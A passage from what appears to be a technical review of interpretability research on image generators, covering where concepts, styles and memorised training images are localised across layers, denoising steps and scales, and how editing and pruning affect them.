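One example in the paper has four clusters on a line, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. Neighbours within a pair are 200 apart, and $\ln 200 \approx 5.3$. The two pairs are at least 29,800 apart, and $\ln 29{,}800 \approx 10.3$. A point that receives noise for well under 5.3 units of time returns to its own cluster when denoised. Between roughly 5.3 and 10.3 it returns to either cluster of its own pair, and beyond that it can end up in any of the four. Generation runs from high noise to low, so it determines the pair first and the cluster later. The paper proves more general versions of this result, with extra terms for how closely the output has to match.

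The derivation assumes a perfect denoiser and does not involve layers. The windows follow from the distances between groups of images, so any network that denoises well should have them, however many layers handle the content. *Blink of an eye* (2025) extends the theory to autoregressive models and finds narrow windows there too.

Li and Chen's experiments also concern details that the prompt largely leaves open, such as the technician's sex. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, tested when the condition itself matters. They studied the transformers DiT-XL, which generates images from a class label such as "golden retriever", and Stable Diffusion 3 medium. Time runs from $t = 1$, pure noise, to $t = 0$, the clean image.

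When DiT-XL received the label only between $t = 0.7$ and $t = 0.2$, it still drew a recognisable golden retriever. The result was much worse when it received the label only outside that interval. The researchers then supplied the label only in an interval lasting a tenth of the run, and varied when that interval occurred. Classification errors were lowest when the interval ran from about $t = 0.5$ to $t = 0.4$, but they were high for every interval, so no single short interval was enough.

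Zhang and colleagues also restricted each image patch to attending only to nearby patches. With a radius of three patches throughout the run, DiT-XL produced several small dogs merged into one another. Allowing full attention only between $t = 0.7$ and $t = 0.2$ gave a far more coherent dog than allowing it only outside that interval. When they varied the timing of a window of full attention, it worked best centred near $t = 0.4$. DiT-XL therefore needs the label and communication across the whole image at about the same time. Stable Diffusion 3 needs both very close to $t = 1$.

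In DiT-XL, the label changes the model's prediction most near $t = 0.2$. But when Zhang and colleagues added noise to images and removed it without the label, the class began to change only once the noise reached about $t = 0.5$. The label therefore affects the prediction most when the class is mostly settled, which they regard as wasted computation. For causal tracing, this means a layer could strongly affect one step's prediction but hardly affect the finished image, so scores based on the prediction and scores based on the image can point to different steps.

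The interventions by Zhang, Balaji, Liu and their respective colleagues all changed every block at once. They can show that content depends on particular steps, but networks like the rotating one and the even one could both produce these results.

### A generator that needs one step

If repeated steps cause the spread, a generator that needs only one step should show concentrated effects. SDXL Turbo comes close to providing this test. It is a model trained from SD-XL to produce an image in one to four steps, and it keeps a UNet with cross-attention. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) studied the 11 blocks through which the caption enters this UNet.

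They removed each block's contribution in turn for five prompts and compared the images by eye. Four blocks had a relatively strong effect, especially two of them. Removing a late block in the first half of the UNet changed the whole composition, and removing an early block in the second half took away most colours and textures. Another block in the second half added local details, while the mid-block's effect was hard to describe.

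Four of 11 blocks is less concentrated than it sounds, because these four are large. Each contains ten transformer layers, so together they hold 40 of the 70 cross-attention layers in SD-XL's design, and the other seven blocks share the remaining 30. Removing a block with more layers is a bigger intervention, which may account for some of the difference. The experiment also tests only whether a block is necessary, not whether it is sufficient.

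Surkov and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on the four blocks. A sparse autoencoder approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large learned set, here 5,120 per block. An experimenter can add or subtract features one at a time. To see which blocks matter for which edits, the researchers generated pairs of images from the same noise with slightly different prompts, such as one for a bunny and one for a pig. They ranked the features by how much they differed within a pair and moved the top ones from one run to the other.

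For changes of colour, material, background and style, most of the selected features came from the block that adds colours and textures. For the other edits, most came from the block that adds local details. Few came from the composition block, even though removing it changed the whole picture. This is probably because two images made from the same noise and nearly the same prompt have much the same composition, and the ranking selects only what differs between them. The counts show how often a block's features rank highly, not how much of the edit the block causes.

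These results show that layers can divide the work within one pass, so the division does not require repeated steps. They don't show whether any one attribute is concentrated. A style located mainly in one block would fit the prediction. But Surkov and colleagues ran this benchmark with four steps and averaged the features over them, and they did not compare how spread out attributes are in SDXL Turbo and SD-XL.

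(They also looked briefly at FLUX-schnell, another few-step generator. Several exploratory tests pointed to layer 18, the same block whose removal erased a concept in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. But to insert a feature with high quality, they added it to the output of every layer from 18 onwards.)

Their tests with more steps give some evidence on whether layers change function during a run. The features they had learned from single-step images also described SD-XL's activations well in a 20-step run, and after the first few steps, the active features overlapped strongly between consecutive steps. This is some evidence against a network like the rotating one, although some overlap is expected because consecutive latents are similar. When they switched features on for only five of 25 steps, those in the colour and texture block began to affect the image later in the run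 than those in the composition block. A block may therefore compute much the same thing throughout the run while its influence on the finished image varies.

### Varying the layer and the step together

*An Image is Worth Multiple Words* (2023) comes closest to mapping a text-to-image UNet by both layer and denoising stage. It gave different prompts to different cross-attention layers at different stages, where $t_1$ is the earliest stage.

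| Attribute | Stage | Cross-attention layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | $t_1$ | mainly 6, 8 and 9 |
| Objects | $t_2$ and $t_3$ | 6 to 9 |
| Colour and style | $t_1$ and $t_2$ | 3 to 5 and 10 to 13 |

Layout and objects enter through nearly the same layers but at different stages, so an experiment that treats all steps alike cannot separate them. Layout and colour overlap in time but enter through different layers. If this map and LocoGen number the layers the same way, the layers for objects include those that LocoGen found in Stable Diffusion 1.5. However, LocoGen placed style at layers 8 and 9, which this map leaves out.

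For objects, the map gives the same group of layers at $t_2$ and $t_3$, though its resolution is coarse. If different layers handled objects at different steps, the two groups should differ. Adding up the steps therefore does not seem to make object words appear to enter through more layers than they do. But changing prompts can find only the layers where text enters, and Basu and colleagues found most of their causal layers elsewhere.

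No published study seems to have traced layers and steps together for the attributes that Basu and colleagues traced, so it is unknown whether content that looks spread across a UNet's layers over a whole run occupies fewer layers at a given step. Other studies cover parts of the problem. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) follows Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six points in a run, but only in the mid-block's cross-attention layer. Plattner and colleagues restored single activations at single steps in WaLa and found one decisive place, at the first step, but they were studying a failure of 3D geometry. Yao and colleagues traced layers and steps together, but in a masked diffusion language model.

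The set of causal layers is probably narrower at the first step. If both runs start from the same noise, restoring the first self-attention layer changes nothing at that step, and restoring any other layer before the caption takes effect should change almost nothing. For objects, the caption seems to take effect around cross-attention layers 6 to 9, near the middle of the UNet, so most layers in the down-blocks should be unable to restore an object until the latent contains it. Some of the spread measured across all steps would then come from repeated denoising, but there could still be many causal layers after the middle at every step.

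Restoring each layer for five steps at a time would test this, and would take 700 restorations per caption in a 50-step run. If only a few layers can restore an object in the first five steps but many can in later steps, iteration accounts for much of the spread. If as many layers can restore it in the first five steps as over the whole run, the cause must lie within a single pass.

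## Images as output: evidence from autoregressive image models

Knowledge may also look more spread out in image generators because a picture is a different kind of output from a word. Testing this requires image generators that don't use diffusion, ideally including one that produces both text and images with the same network.

### One word or a whole picture

When GPT completes "The Space Needle is in downtown", the experimenter measures only the probability of "Seattle" at the final position. A layer affects that probability only if its contribution reaches the vector at that position. Stable Diffusion outputs a grid of 4,096 points, and Van Gogh's style can appear at any of them, in the colours, outlines or brushwork. Many pictures also match the same caption, so a restoration can succeed by producing a different picture in Van Gogh's style from the one in the clean run.

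This argument combines a claim about the network with a claim about the score. More layers may hold visual knowledge because a style has many visible parts, and a rating of the whole image may reflect partial contributions that the probability of a single token does not show.

The choice of score alone could make a large difference to how localised knowledge appears. In the earlier made-up model, ten layers each add 1 to a logit that starts at −5, and restoring one of them recovers about 1% of the lost probability. Suppose each layer instead supplies one visible sign of a style, such as thick outlines or a yellow sky, and the image score rises equally with each sign. Restoring one layer now recovers 10% of the loss, although the contributions are no more spread out than before. Real CLIP scores need not add up so evenly, but Zhang and Nanda found a related effect in GPT-2 XL, where the last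 subject token stood out less when they scored logits instead of probabilities.

Written words in images give the overall argument some support. A word on a sign has one correct spelling, much as a factual question has one correct answer, and Staniszewski and colleagues found that one to three layers controlled the written text in each of their models. However, the type of output cannot explain everything, because the traces in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* differed widely between Stable Diffusion, SD-XL and DeepFloyd, which all produce images.

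### Predicting the next scale

An autoregressive image model first needs a way to turn pictures into tokens. Early models cut the picture into a grid and wrote its tokens row by row, like text. *Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced next-scale prediction, in which the model writes a whole coarse grid at once, then a finer one, and so on. If $y$ is the prompt and $r_s$ the grid of tokens at scale $s$, the probability of an image with $K$ scales is

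$$p(r \mid y) = \prod_{s=1}^{K} p(r_s \mid r_{<s},\, y)$$

To build the picture, the system looks up a vector for each token, enlarges each grid to the current resolution and adds the grids together:

$$f_s = \sum_{i=1}^{s} \text{upsample}\big(\text{lookup}(r_i)\big)$$

Each grid therefore adds what the coarser ones left out. The early grids set the layout and viewpoint, and the later ones fill in details such as facial features.

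This method doesn't use denoising, but it still generates the image in repeated steps, each building on a rough version of the whole picture. Using it in the comparison therefore removes diffusion but keeps iteration.

### Locating a concept by layer, scale and position

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, looked for the places where the next-scale model Infinity takes in a concept from its prompt. Their method, LoCo, gives a score to every combination of layer $\ell$, scale $s$ and grid position $p$. For a concept whose name consists of the tokens in the set $I$, the score is

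$$\text{score}_{\ell,s,p} = \left\lVert \left[\sum_{j\in I} \text{attn}^{1}_{p,j}\, v^{1}_{j}\,;\ \dots\ ;\ \sum_{j\in I} \text{attn}^{H}_{p,j}\, v^{H}_{j}\right] \right\rVert_2$$

This score uses the same attention weights and value vectors as the attention contribution for diffusion transformers, but it concatenates the results of the $H$ heads instead of adding them, and it omits the matrix that projects each result into the image stream. Two heads whose contributions cancel after projection therefore still produce a high score.

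The researchers average the scores over many prompts for the same concept and rank all combinations together. They then test the top 5% by swapping prompts. For example, when the prompt is "The Batman walking in a snowy forest", the cross-attention at those places receives "a person walking in a snowy forest" instead.

On 4,703 prompts that tend to elicit inappropriate images, this swap reduced nudity detections in Infinity's images from 211 to 55. In a separate test for violence, detections fell from 1,282 to 251. The selected places therefore matter a great deal for these concepts, but they also affect other content. With the nudity swap, FID on ordinary captions worsened from 29.3 to 52.4.

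Jiang and colleagues also compared the highest-scoring 5% with other selections of the same size. The table gives CLIP scores for Infinity, averaged over 500 prompts.

| Places changed | Match with the concept | Match with the background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.284 | 0.312 |
| 5% with the lowest scores | 0.282 | 0.311 |
| 5% at random | 0.252 | 0.264 |
| 5% with the highest scores | 0.185 | 0.311 |

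Changing the highest-scoring places has about three times the effect of changing random ones, which suggests that Infinity doesn't use the concept's name equally everywhere. It is odd, though, that changes at random places damage the background, because the neutral prompt describes the same background. The paper elsewhere attributes the fall from 0.284 to 0.185 to fine-tuning, so the table may not show the effect of swapping prompts at all.

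### How concentrated the places are

Jiang and colleagues call the routes for concepts in Infinity "highly localized" because a small share of places has most of the effect. But they also report that each concept is spread over more than one layer and appears first at coarse scales. Their ranking could have put all the top places in one layer, so the spread over layers is a finding, provided that scores from different layers are comparable.

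To test which dimension matters, they fine-tuned Infinity to stop producing nudity and restricted where the changes could act.

| Where fine-tuning could act | Nudity detections | FID on ordinary captions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere (original model) | 211 | 29.3 |
| Everywhere | 82 | 30.1 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.2 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.2 |
| Selected combinations of layer and scale | 87 | 31.9 |
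| Selected combinations of layer, scale and position | 75 | 29.9 |

Fine-tuning only selected layers achieved almost 90% of the reduction that unrestricted fine-tuning did, while fine-tuning only selected scales achieved 40%. This suggests that the concept is more concentrated by layer than by scale. But the paper does not state how many layers or scales each version used, and a version that covers more of the network has an advantage.

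Selecting the top 1% of places reduced detections from 211 to 118. Selecting 3% reduced them to 88, 5% to 75 and 10% to 59. The first 1% thus removed 93 detections and the next 9% only 59 more, so the effect is concentrated in a small share of places, while many others each contribute less.

The paper also states that 94.7% of the "targeted concept signals" are intercepted at the first two scales. It doesn't define this measure, and a simple count of positions is unlikely to give such a high figure. For example, six square grids with sides of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 have 1,365 positions in total, and the first two grids hold only five of them. Even if all five ranked in the top 5% in every layer, they would make up only about 7% of the positions selected. The figure might instead refer to signal strength, but without a definition it is not usable evidence of concentration by scale.

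The selected places are stable for a given concept. Jiang and colleagues measured the overlap between selections as the number of places in both divided by the number in at least one. For four concepts (Van Gogh, Batman, nudity and the Eiffel Tower), the average overlap was 89.6% between random seeds and 83.7% between prompts. Between different concepts it was only 4.4%, compared with the 2.6% expected from two random selections of 5% of places. In the diffusion transformer SANA, different concepts mostly used the same few blocks. The two results are compatible because LoCo's unit is much smaller than a block, so two concepts can share a layer and still occupy different points of the grid.

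### A diffusion model among the test cases

Jiang and colleagues report similar results for HunyuanImage-3.0, which they misclassify as another next-scale model. According to its developers' *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), it is built on a decoder-only language model and predicts text one token at a time, but generates images by diffusion. Its input sequence includes an embedding of the denoising timestep. Braun, Rohrbach and Cavallaro (2026) also classify it as diffusion-based in *The Elephant in the Question*. Jiang and colleagues may have been misled by the technical report's abstract, which describes the whole system as working "within an autoregressive framework".

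It is therefore unclear what the scales in LoCo's results for HunyuanImage-3.0 refer to. The cross-attention formula doesn't fit the model directly either, because text and image tokens share one attention sequence. Whatever those results measure, they are not evidence about images made without diffusion. The third model, InfinityStar, generates videos by next-scale prediction, but Jiang and colleagues used it to test fine-tuning on new subjects and did not report the same controls for it as for Infinity.

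Infinity generates images without denoising but still takes in a concept at several layers, scales and positions, so this kind of spread does not require diffusion. However, the result does not show that generating images causes the spread, because Infinity also receives the prompt through cross-attention at many depths and builds its output in repeated steps.

Like prompt swapping in diffusion models, LoCo finds only the layers where the concept's name enters the computation. A layer that only carries a half-finished image of Batman forward might score low in LoCo and still show a causal effect in a trace like that of Basu and colleagues.

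### The missing comparison

The most direct test would be to trace a decoder-only model that generates image tokens after text tokens, using the method Meng and colleagues applied to GPT-2 XL. Liquid and Janus-Pro are suitable models. Both receive the prompt as ordinary tokens at the first layer, then generate an image one token at a time, with 1,024 tokens per image in Liquid and 576 in Janus-Pro.

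An experimenter could ask an autoregressive model that generates both text and images to name the city where the Space Needle stands, and then to draw the Space Needle. For each task, they would add the same noise to the subject, restore the same ten MLP outputs at the subject's last token, and divide the recovery by the damage. Both tasks would use the same weights and feed in the prompt the same way. If generating images causes knowledge to spread across layers, the band of layers where restoration works should be wider for the drawing than for the word.

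Published traces of this kind are hard to find. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) described the use of causal tracing in multimodal models as relatively limited, and its examples other than diffusion models are systems that answer questions about images.

*Understand Before You Generate* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied LlamaGen-B, a small model that draws an image of a given class as a sequence of 256 tokens, and found that two slightly different views of the same picture can produce completely different tokens. The probability of the clean image's tokens would therefore be a poor score, because a restored run might draw the right building slightly to the left and still score badly. A classifier that names the city in the finished picture would be a closer equivalent to a language model's probability of "Seattle". Scoring the same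 pictures with CLIP as well would separate the two claims. If many more layers counted as causal with CLIP than with the classifier, CLIP's whole-image score would be responsible for part of the spread.

LlamaGen-B's attention maps also show where such a trace might find effects. Each new image token attends mainly to the token that specifies the class and to neighbouring image tokens, so content can reach it either directly from the class token or through image tokens already generated. Yue and colleagues masked random parts of the attention maps during training to make the model rely less on neighbouring tokens, but did not trace how much content travels by each route.

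### One text state that sets the picture

Braun and colleagues came closer to the missing experiment. Their method, V-Lens, takes the hidden state of one text token, rescales it, and inserts it into a second prompt, "a photo of a thing", in place of the state for "thing". The model then generates an image. To choose the insertion layer, they took the states of 12 common nouns, such as "elephant" and "piano", from a plain sentence and inserted each at the same layer it came from. They used the latest tested layer at which CLIP picked the right noun from a list of 100 names for all 12 images.

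| Model | How it generates images | Latest layer that worked for all 12 nouns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liquid | Token by token | 6 of 28 |
| Janus-Pro | Token by token | 8 of 30 |
| BAGEL | Denoising | 8 of 28 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | Denoising | 9 of 32 |
| SenseNova-U1 | Denoising | 24 of 42 |
| Show-o2 | Denoising | 27 of 28 |

In every model, replacing one vector at one text position was enough to determine the object in the picture. In Liquid, that object appears across an image of 1,024 tokens, so an output with many parts can have a localised source. The depths don't depend simply on the method of generation either. BAGEL and HunyuanImage-3.0 are denoisers, but their depths are close to those of the two token-by-token models and far from those of the other two denoisers.

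The procedure resembles restoring a hidden state in a run that has lost its subject, but it is not a full trace. A hidden state contains everything the lower layers have added, so the experiment cannot distinguish MLPs from attention or identify a band of layers. The rest of the prompt is also nearly empty, so it offers no competing content. In the models where later insertions fail, the image tokens may already have received information from the word "thing" in the layers below, but Braun and colleagues did not test this.

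They also used V-Lens on questions that describe an object without naming it, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" They took the state of the description's last word ("webs") from different layers, but always inserted it at the insertion layer chosen for that model. In Liquid, the described object appeared for 2 of 13 questions when the state came from layer 0, for 7 when it came from layer 2, for 11 from layer 6 and for 12 from layer 8. It appeared for 11 with states from every later layer they tested.

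The object thus becomes available in the first third of Liquid's layers, at the last token of the object's description. This resembles the early site for facts in GPT, although V-Lens shows that the information is present and can be drawn, but not that Liquid uses it to answer. The result was weaker for Janus-Pro, which answered only 6 of the 16 original questions correctly. The object appeared for 4 of those 6 at layer 8 and for at most 2 at any other layer.

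Visual information can also pass through a very small part of a network in the opposite direction, from image to text. *The Narrow Gate* (2024) found that Chameleon and Emu3, which are trained on text and images together, pass information about an image to the text mainly through a single token, the one marking the image's end. Blocking attention to that token harmed performance more than blocking attention to all the image tokens. Models that were not trained on both from the start passed the information through many image tokens. Both groups were processing visual information, so being visual does not determine how widely information spreads.

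## Changing the weights: edits, pruning and memorised images

Restoring activations shows where content passes through a model during a run, but not which weights store it. Researchers have tested claims about storage by changing the weights in one place and checking whether the output changes as intended. They have done this for facts in language models and, in image generators, for styles, people's names and training images that the generator can reproduce almost exactly.

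### Does tracing a fact show where to edit it?

Meng and colleagues used tracing to choose where to edit GPT, and their method, ROME, succeeded by changing the second matrix of a middle-layer MLP. That success doesn't show whether an edit elsewhere would have worked just as well. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this separately for each fact.

They took 652 facts from CounterFact that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced the MLPs in windows of five layers and kept the highest normalised effect at each layer. They also edited the fact with ROME at nine of the model's 28 layers, to make it give a false answer. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ its probability afterwards, the edit's score is

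$$\frac{p' - p}{1 - p}$$

If GPT-J stores each fact where tracing finds it, edits should score higher at layers with a large tracing effect. The correlation between edit score and tracing effect was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. A regression then measured how much of the variation in edit scores each factor could explain.

| Factors in the regression | Share of variation explained |
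| --- | --- |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. The large share of variation attributed to the choice of layer may mostly reflect the lower score at that last layer.

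However, tracing did little better where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues added three other editing methods and four other goals, such as raising or lowering the right answer's probability. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the model had to give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is the goal most similar to tracing. Tests on GPT-2 XL and on a second dataset gave similar results.

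Tracing can still point to a good region on average. ROME works better at the last subject token than at other tokens, as the traces would suggest. Park and Jo also found that the layers of LLaDA with the largest average tracing effects were the best ones to edit, although the match was much weaker in Dream. They averaged over facts before comparing layers, whereas Hase and colleagues tested whether an individual fact's trace helps to edit that fact. Many facts in GPT-J have traces that peak outside layers 4 to 9, for instance in layers 16 to 20, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still works better than editing the layer where each fact's trace peaks.

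Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If ten layers together add 10 to the logit of "Seattle", an edit in an eleventh layer that adds 15 to the logit of "Paris" changes the answer but leaves all ten contributions in place. Even an edit that lowers the probability of "Seattle" may only counteract those contributions rather than remove them.

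The researchers see a difficulty with their own suggestion. Later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, so where a fact enters the residual stream should matter. They conclude that choosing the best place to edit is a different problem from tracing where activations carry a fact, and that a successful edit may therefore add no support to a localisation claim. They don't conclude that the tracing results are wrong.

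### Copying weights instead of activations

A component can also have a strong causal effect because it gathers signals that other components produce. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases by comparing a base model, Llama-3.2-3B, with its instruction-tuned version. The two have the same architecture, so any difference in how they respond to a prompt comes from their weights. For a fixed prompt, the researchers copied either a component's activation or its weights from the tuned model into the base model.

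They measured the effect inside the network. First they found a direction in the residual stream that separates prompts with an instruction, such as one to answer in capital letters, from the same prompts without it. If $F$ is the similarity between a model's internal state and this direction, the score for copying component $c$ is

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base with } c \text{ copied}) - F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned}) - F(\text{base})}$$

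For the capital letters task, copying activations picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights picked out MLP neurons in early layers. The two sets had little overlap. Removing the heads made the tuned model fail, but copying their tuned weights into the base model recovered little of the behaviour. The early neurons had a strong effect in both tests. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons produce the signal and that the heads collect it and pass it on.

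The recovery test favours this conclusion, because it copies weights and so suits components chosen by their weights. For attention heads, the researchers also copied only the query and output matrices, which may make the heads look less important than they are. And the method finds where tuning changed a model, which need not be where the base model keeps what it already knew. Sun and colleagues studied instructions and not facts, so their results don't show that the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL is misplaced. (The freezing experiment by Meng and colleagues is some evidence that those MLPs do more than pass information along.)

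The result matters more for the UNet, where Basu and colleagues had no comparable check. Copying weights could help distinguish layers that produce a style from layers that only carry it.

### Editing how an image generator reads a name

Basu and colleagues did edit weights, but in the text encoder. Their method, Diff-QuickFix, changes the output matrix of one self-attention layer. Each edit uses pairs of captions, one with the concept to remove and one with its replacement. If $k_i$ is the vector that reaches the matrix for the first caption's subject, $v_i$ the layer's original output for the replacement, and $W'$ the original matrix, the new matrix $W$ minimises

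$$\sum_i \lVert W k_i - v_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W - W' \rVert^2$$

The first term moves the layer's output for the old name towards its output for the new one, and the second keeps the matrix close to the original. The expression is quadratic in $W$, so one can solve it directly, without training:

$$W = \Big(\lambda W' + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\Big(\lambda I + \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}\Big)^{-1}$$

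With a single pair and a vector $k$ of length 1, this gives

$$Wk = \frac{v + \lambda W'k}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the output for the old name moves about 91% of the way to the replacement. The output doesn't change for any vector at right angles to $k$, so the edit can redirect "Van Gogh" with little effect on unrelated words.

An edit takes less than a second. In one test, Basu and colleagues changed the model's US president from Donald Trump to Joe Biden. The average CLIP score for the outdated fact fell from 0.28 to 0.23, and the score for the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29.

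The same edit had no useful effect in the other self-attention layers, 1 to 11. Tracing and editing therefore agree on one layer in CLIP, whereas they disagreed for individual facts in GPT-J. But this agreement may come from timing, because information about the name has already spread to other caption tokens by the later layers. The editing methods also differ. ROME searches for a value that makes the chosen layer produce the new answer, whereas Diff-QuickFix uses the layer's own output for another caption. A stronger method might succeed in some of the layers where Diff-QuickFix failed.

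*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* applies nearly the same formula inside the UNet. Its method, LocoEdit, changes the key and value matrices of the few cross-attention layers selected by prompt swapping.

| Generator | Diff-QuickFix, in the text encoder | LocoEdit, in the UNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 1.5 | Works in the first self-attention layer only | Works |
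| OpenJourney | Not given | Works |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Initial results | Works, with a smaller effect on style |
| SD-XL | No single causal layer to edit | Works, with a smaller effect on style |
| DeepFloyd | No single causal layer to edit | Fails |

Prompt swapping may still have chosen the right layers in DeepFloyd, even though LocoEdit failed there. A swap replaces the encoding of the whole caption, while LocoEdit remaps only the last token of the subject. DeepFloyd's T5 encoder has no causal mask, so the other tokens still carry the concept after the edit.

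In Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which have the same design, editing either the first attention layer of the text encoder or a pair of cross-attention layers near the middle of the UNet can remove Van Gogh's style. Both edits probably keep the painter's name from triggering his style, without changing the weights that produce his brushwork. The alternative, that a successful edit shows where the style is stored, would require it to be stored in both places.

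Nobody has made a comparable edit in the residual or self-attention layers where tracing found most of the causal effects. *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* gives two reasons why this is hard. These layers contain nonlinear functions, which rule out a direct solution. Several layers can also restore the content independently, so one would have to edit them all.

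### Training pictures as visual facts

Some training pictures are a closer counterpart to "Seattle" than a style is, because a style has no single correct picture. Given the right caption, Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces these pictures almost pixel for pixel, whatever noise it starts from. The caption corresponds to the prompt about the Space Needle, and the picture corresponds to "Seattle", the one correct completion.

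The caption enters through cross-attention, so that is an obvious place to look for signs of memorisation. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) found in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* that, with ordinary captions, more than 80% of the attention goes to a meaningless marker at the start of the caption. With captions of memorised pictures, a much larger share stays on a few specific tokens throughout denoising.

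Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NeMo*, searched for the individual neurons responsible for memorisation. Their method, NeMo, examines the value vectors of the seven cross-attention layers in the UNet's down-blocks and mid-block, counting each entry of a vector as a neuron. It first switches off neurons that respond unusually strongly to a caption until the memorisation disappears. Then it switches them back on, by layer and then one by one, leaving off only those needed to suppress the memorisation. To measure memorisation, it compares the first denoising step from different starting noise, because a memorised caption pushes every run in the same direction.

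For pictures that the model copied exactly, the median number of neurons that had to be switched off to stop the copying was four. For 28 captions, one neuron was enough. Switching off the selected neurons lowered similarity to the training picture, measured with the copy-detection network SSCD, from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons left it at 0.80. For captions that reproduce only part of a picture, such as its layout, the median was 21 neurons, and about a third of these captions required 50 or more.

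This looks far more localised than the tracing results for the UNet, but the neurons can't hold the pictures themselves. Two neurons in the first of these layers accounted for 17% of the exactly copied pictures. One responds to captions about people, and the other was involved in several podcast covers. A single neuron supplies only one number per caption token, which is too little to hold the details of even one cover. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the UNet carry it out. NeMo's neurons are thus similar to the layers that prompt swapping finds, because a caption needs them to call up a picture that must come from elsewhere.

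They chose the layers based on preliminary tests. Blocking value layers in the up-blocks hardly reduced the copying, and switching off neurons in convolutional layers didn't prevent it. The second result is weak evidence that convolutional layers don't store the images, because if many neurons each contribute a little, removing some may leave enough of the picture intact.

### Pictures that return after pruning

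Several of the same researchers later tested whether pruning removes memorised pictures. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) pruned Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two methods, NeMo and Wanda. Wanda removes 1% of the weights in certain feed-forward layers, chosen by the size of each weight and of the activation it acts on. The researchers then searched for other text encodings, not tied to any written caption, that would make the pruned model produce the picture again. The table gives the share of pictures that a model reproduced in at least one of ten attempts.

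| Model and treatment | With the original caption | With other encodings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, NeMo | 6% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0, Wanda | 0% | 53% |

A search like this could in principle put the picture into the encoding itself, even if the model had never stored it. The researchers therefore ran the same search for pictures the model had not memorised. It reproduced at most 2% of them, and reliably producing one took more than ten times as much searching. The pruned models had evidently kept most of the memorised pictures and lost only the connection to the original caption.

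Kowalczuk and colleagues go further and argue that memorisation is not local at all. They give three kinds of evidence.

**Scattered triggers.** All 100 searches for the same picture, each started from a random point, succeeded. The resulting encodings were even further apart than the starting points.

During the first denoising step, activations differed about as much between encodings that led to the same picture as between captions of different memorised pictures.

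When Wanda selected weights for two encodings of the same picture, the two sets overlapped by less than 60% in most layers. NeMo's overlap was above 80% in every layer except the first, but this is partly because layers where it selected nothing count as full agreement.

The second kind of evidence is weaker than it sounds for the cross-attention layers. Their value vectors are a fixed matrix multiplied by the text encoding, so encodings that are far apart will generally produce values that are far apart, wherever the picture is stored. Other types of layer showed similar differences, but only in the first step. All these encodings might still activate the same small group of weights later in the network or later in the run.

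The inconsistent weights show that NeMo and Wanda can't identify a unique location where an image is stored. This is strong evidence against the claim that a few cross-attention neurons store an image, but it isn't evidence that the image is spread over the whole network.

Attempts to remove memorised images provide the most direct argument for wide storage. After Kowalczuk and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4 against many different encodings, the same search recovered only 2% of the memorised images, and image quality did not suffer. In Stable Diffusion 2.0, the search recovered 6%. Pruning 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, also removed the memorised images, but it badly damaged the model's other images.

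Fine-tuning the whole network shows that changing all of it is enough, but not that it is necessary. The researchers report that fine-tuning with LoRA failed, and they take this as further support for global changes. But LoRA limits the rank of the change to each matrix, not the number of layers changed. Fine-tuning one block at a time, against the same range of encodings, would better test whether the images are stored in a few layers.

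### Local by direction instead of by layer

Weights can also be localised in a sense that has nothing to do with layers. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models*, studied LoRA adapters that people train to teach an image generator a new style or character. They split each adapter's change to a matrix into separate components,

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

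where each component reads the input along one direction, $v_i$, and writes to the output along another, $u_i$. They then measured how far each component lies within the $K$ strongest directions of the original matrix:

$$a_i = \lVert P_L u_i \rVert^2 \, \lVert P_R v_i \rVert^2$$

$P_L$ projects a vector onto the $K$ strongest output directions, and $P_R$ projects one onto the $K$ strongest input directions. A component that uses only those directions scores 1. For an $m$-by-$n$ matrix, a random component scores $K^2/(mn)$ on average, which is 0.01 for a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix with $K = 100$.

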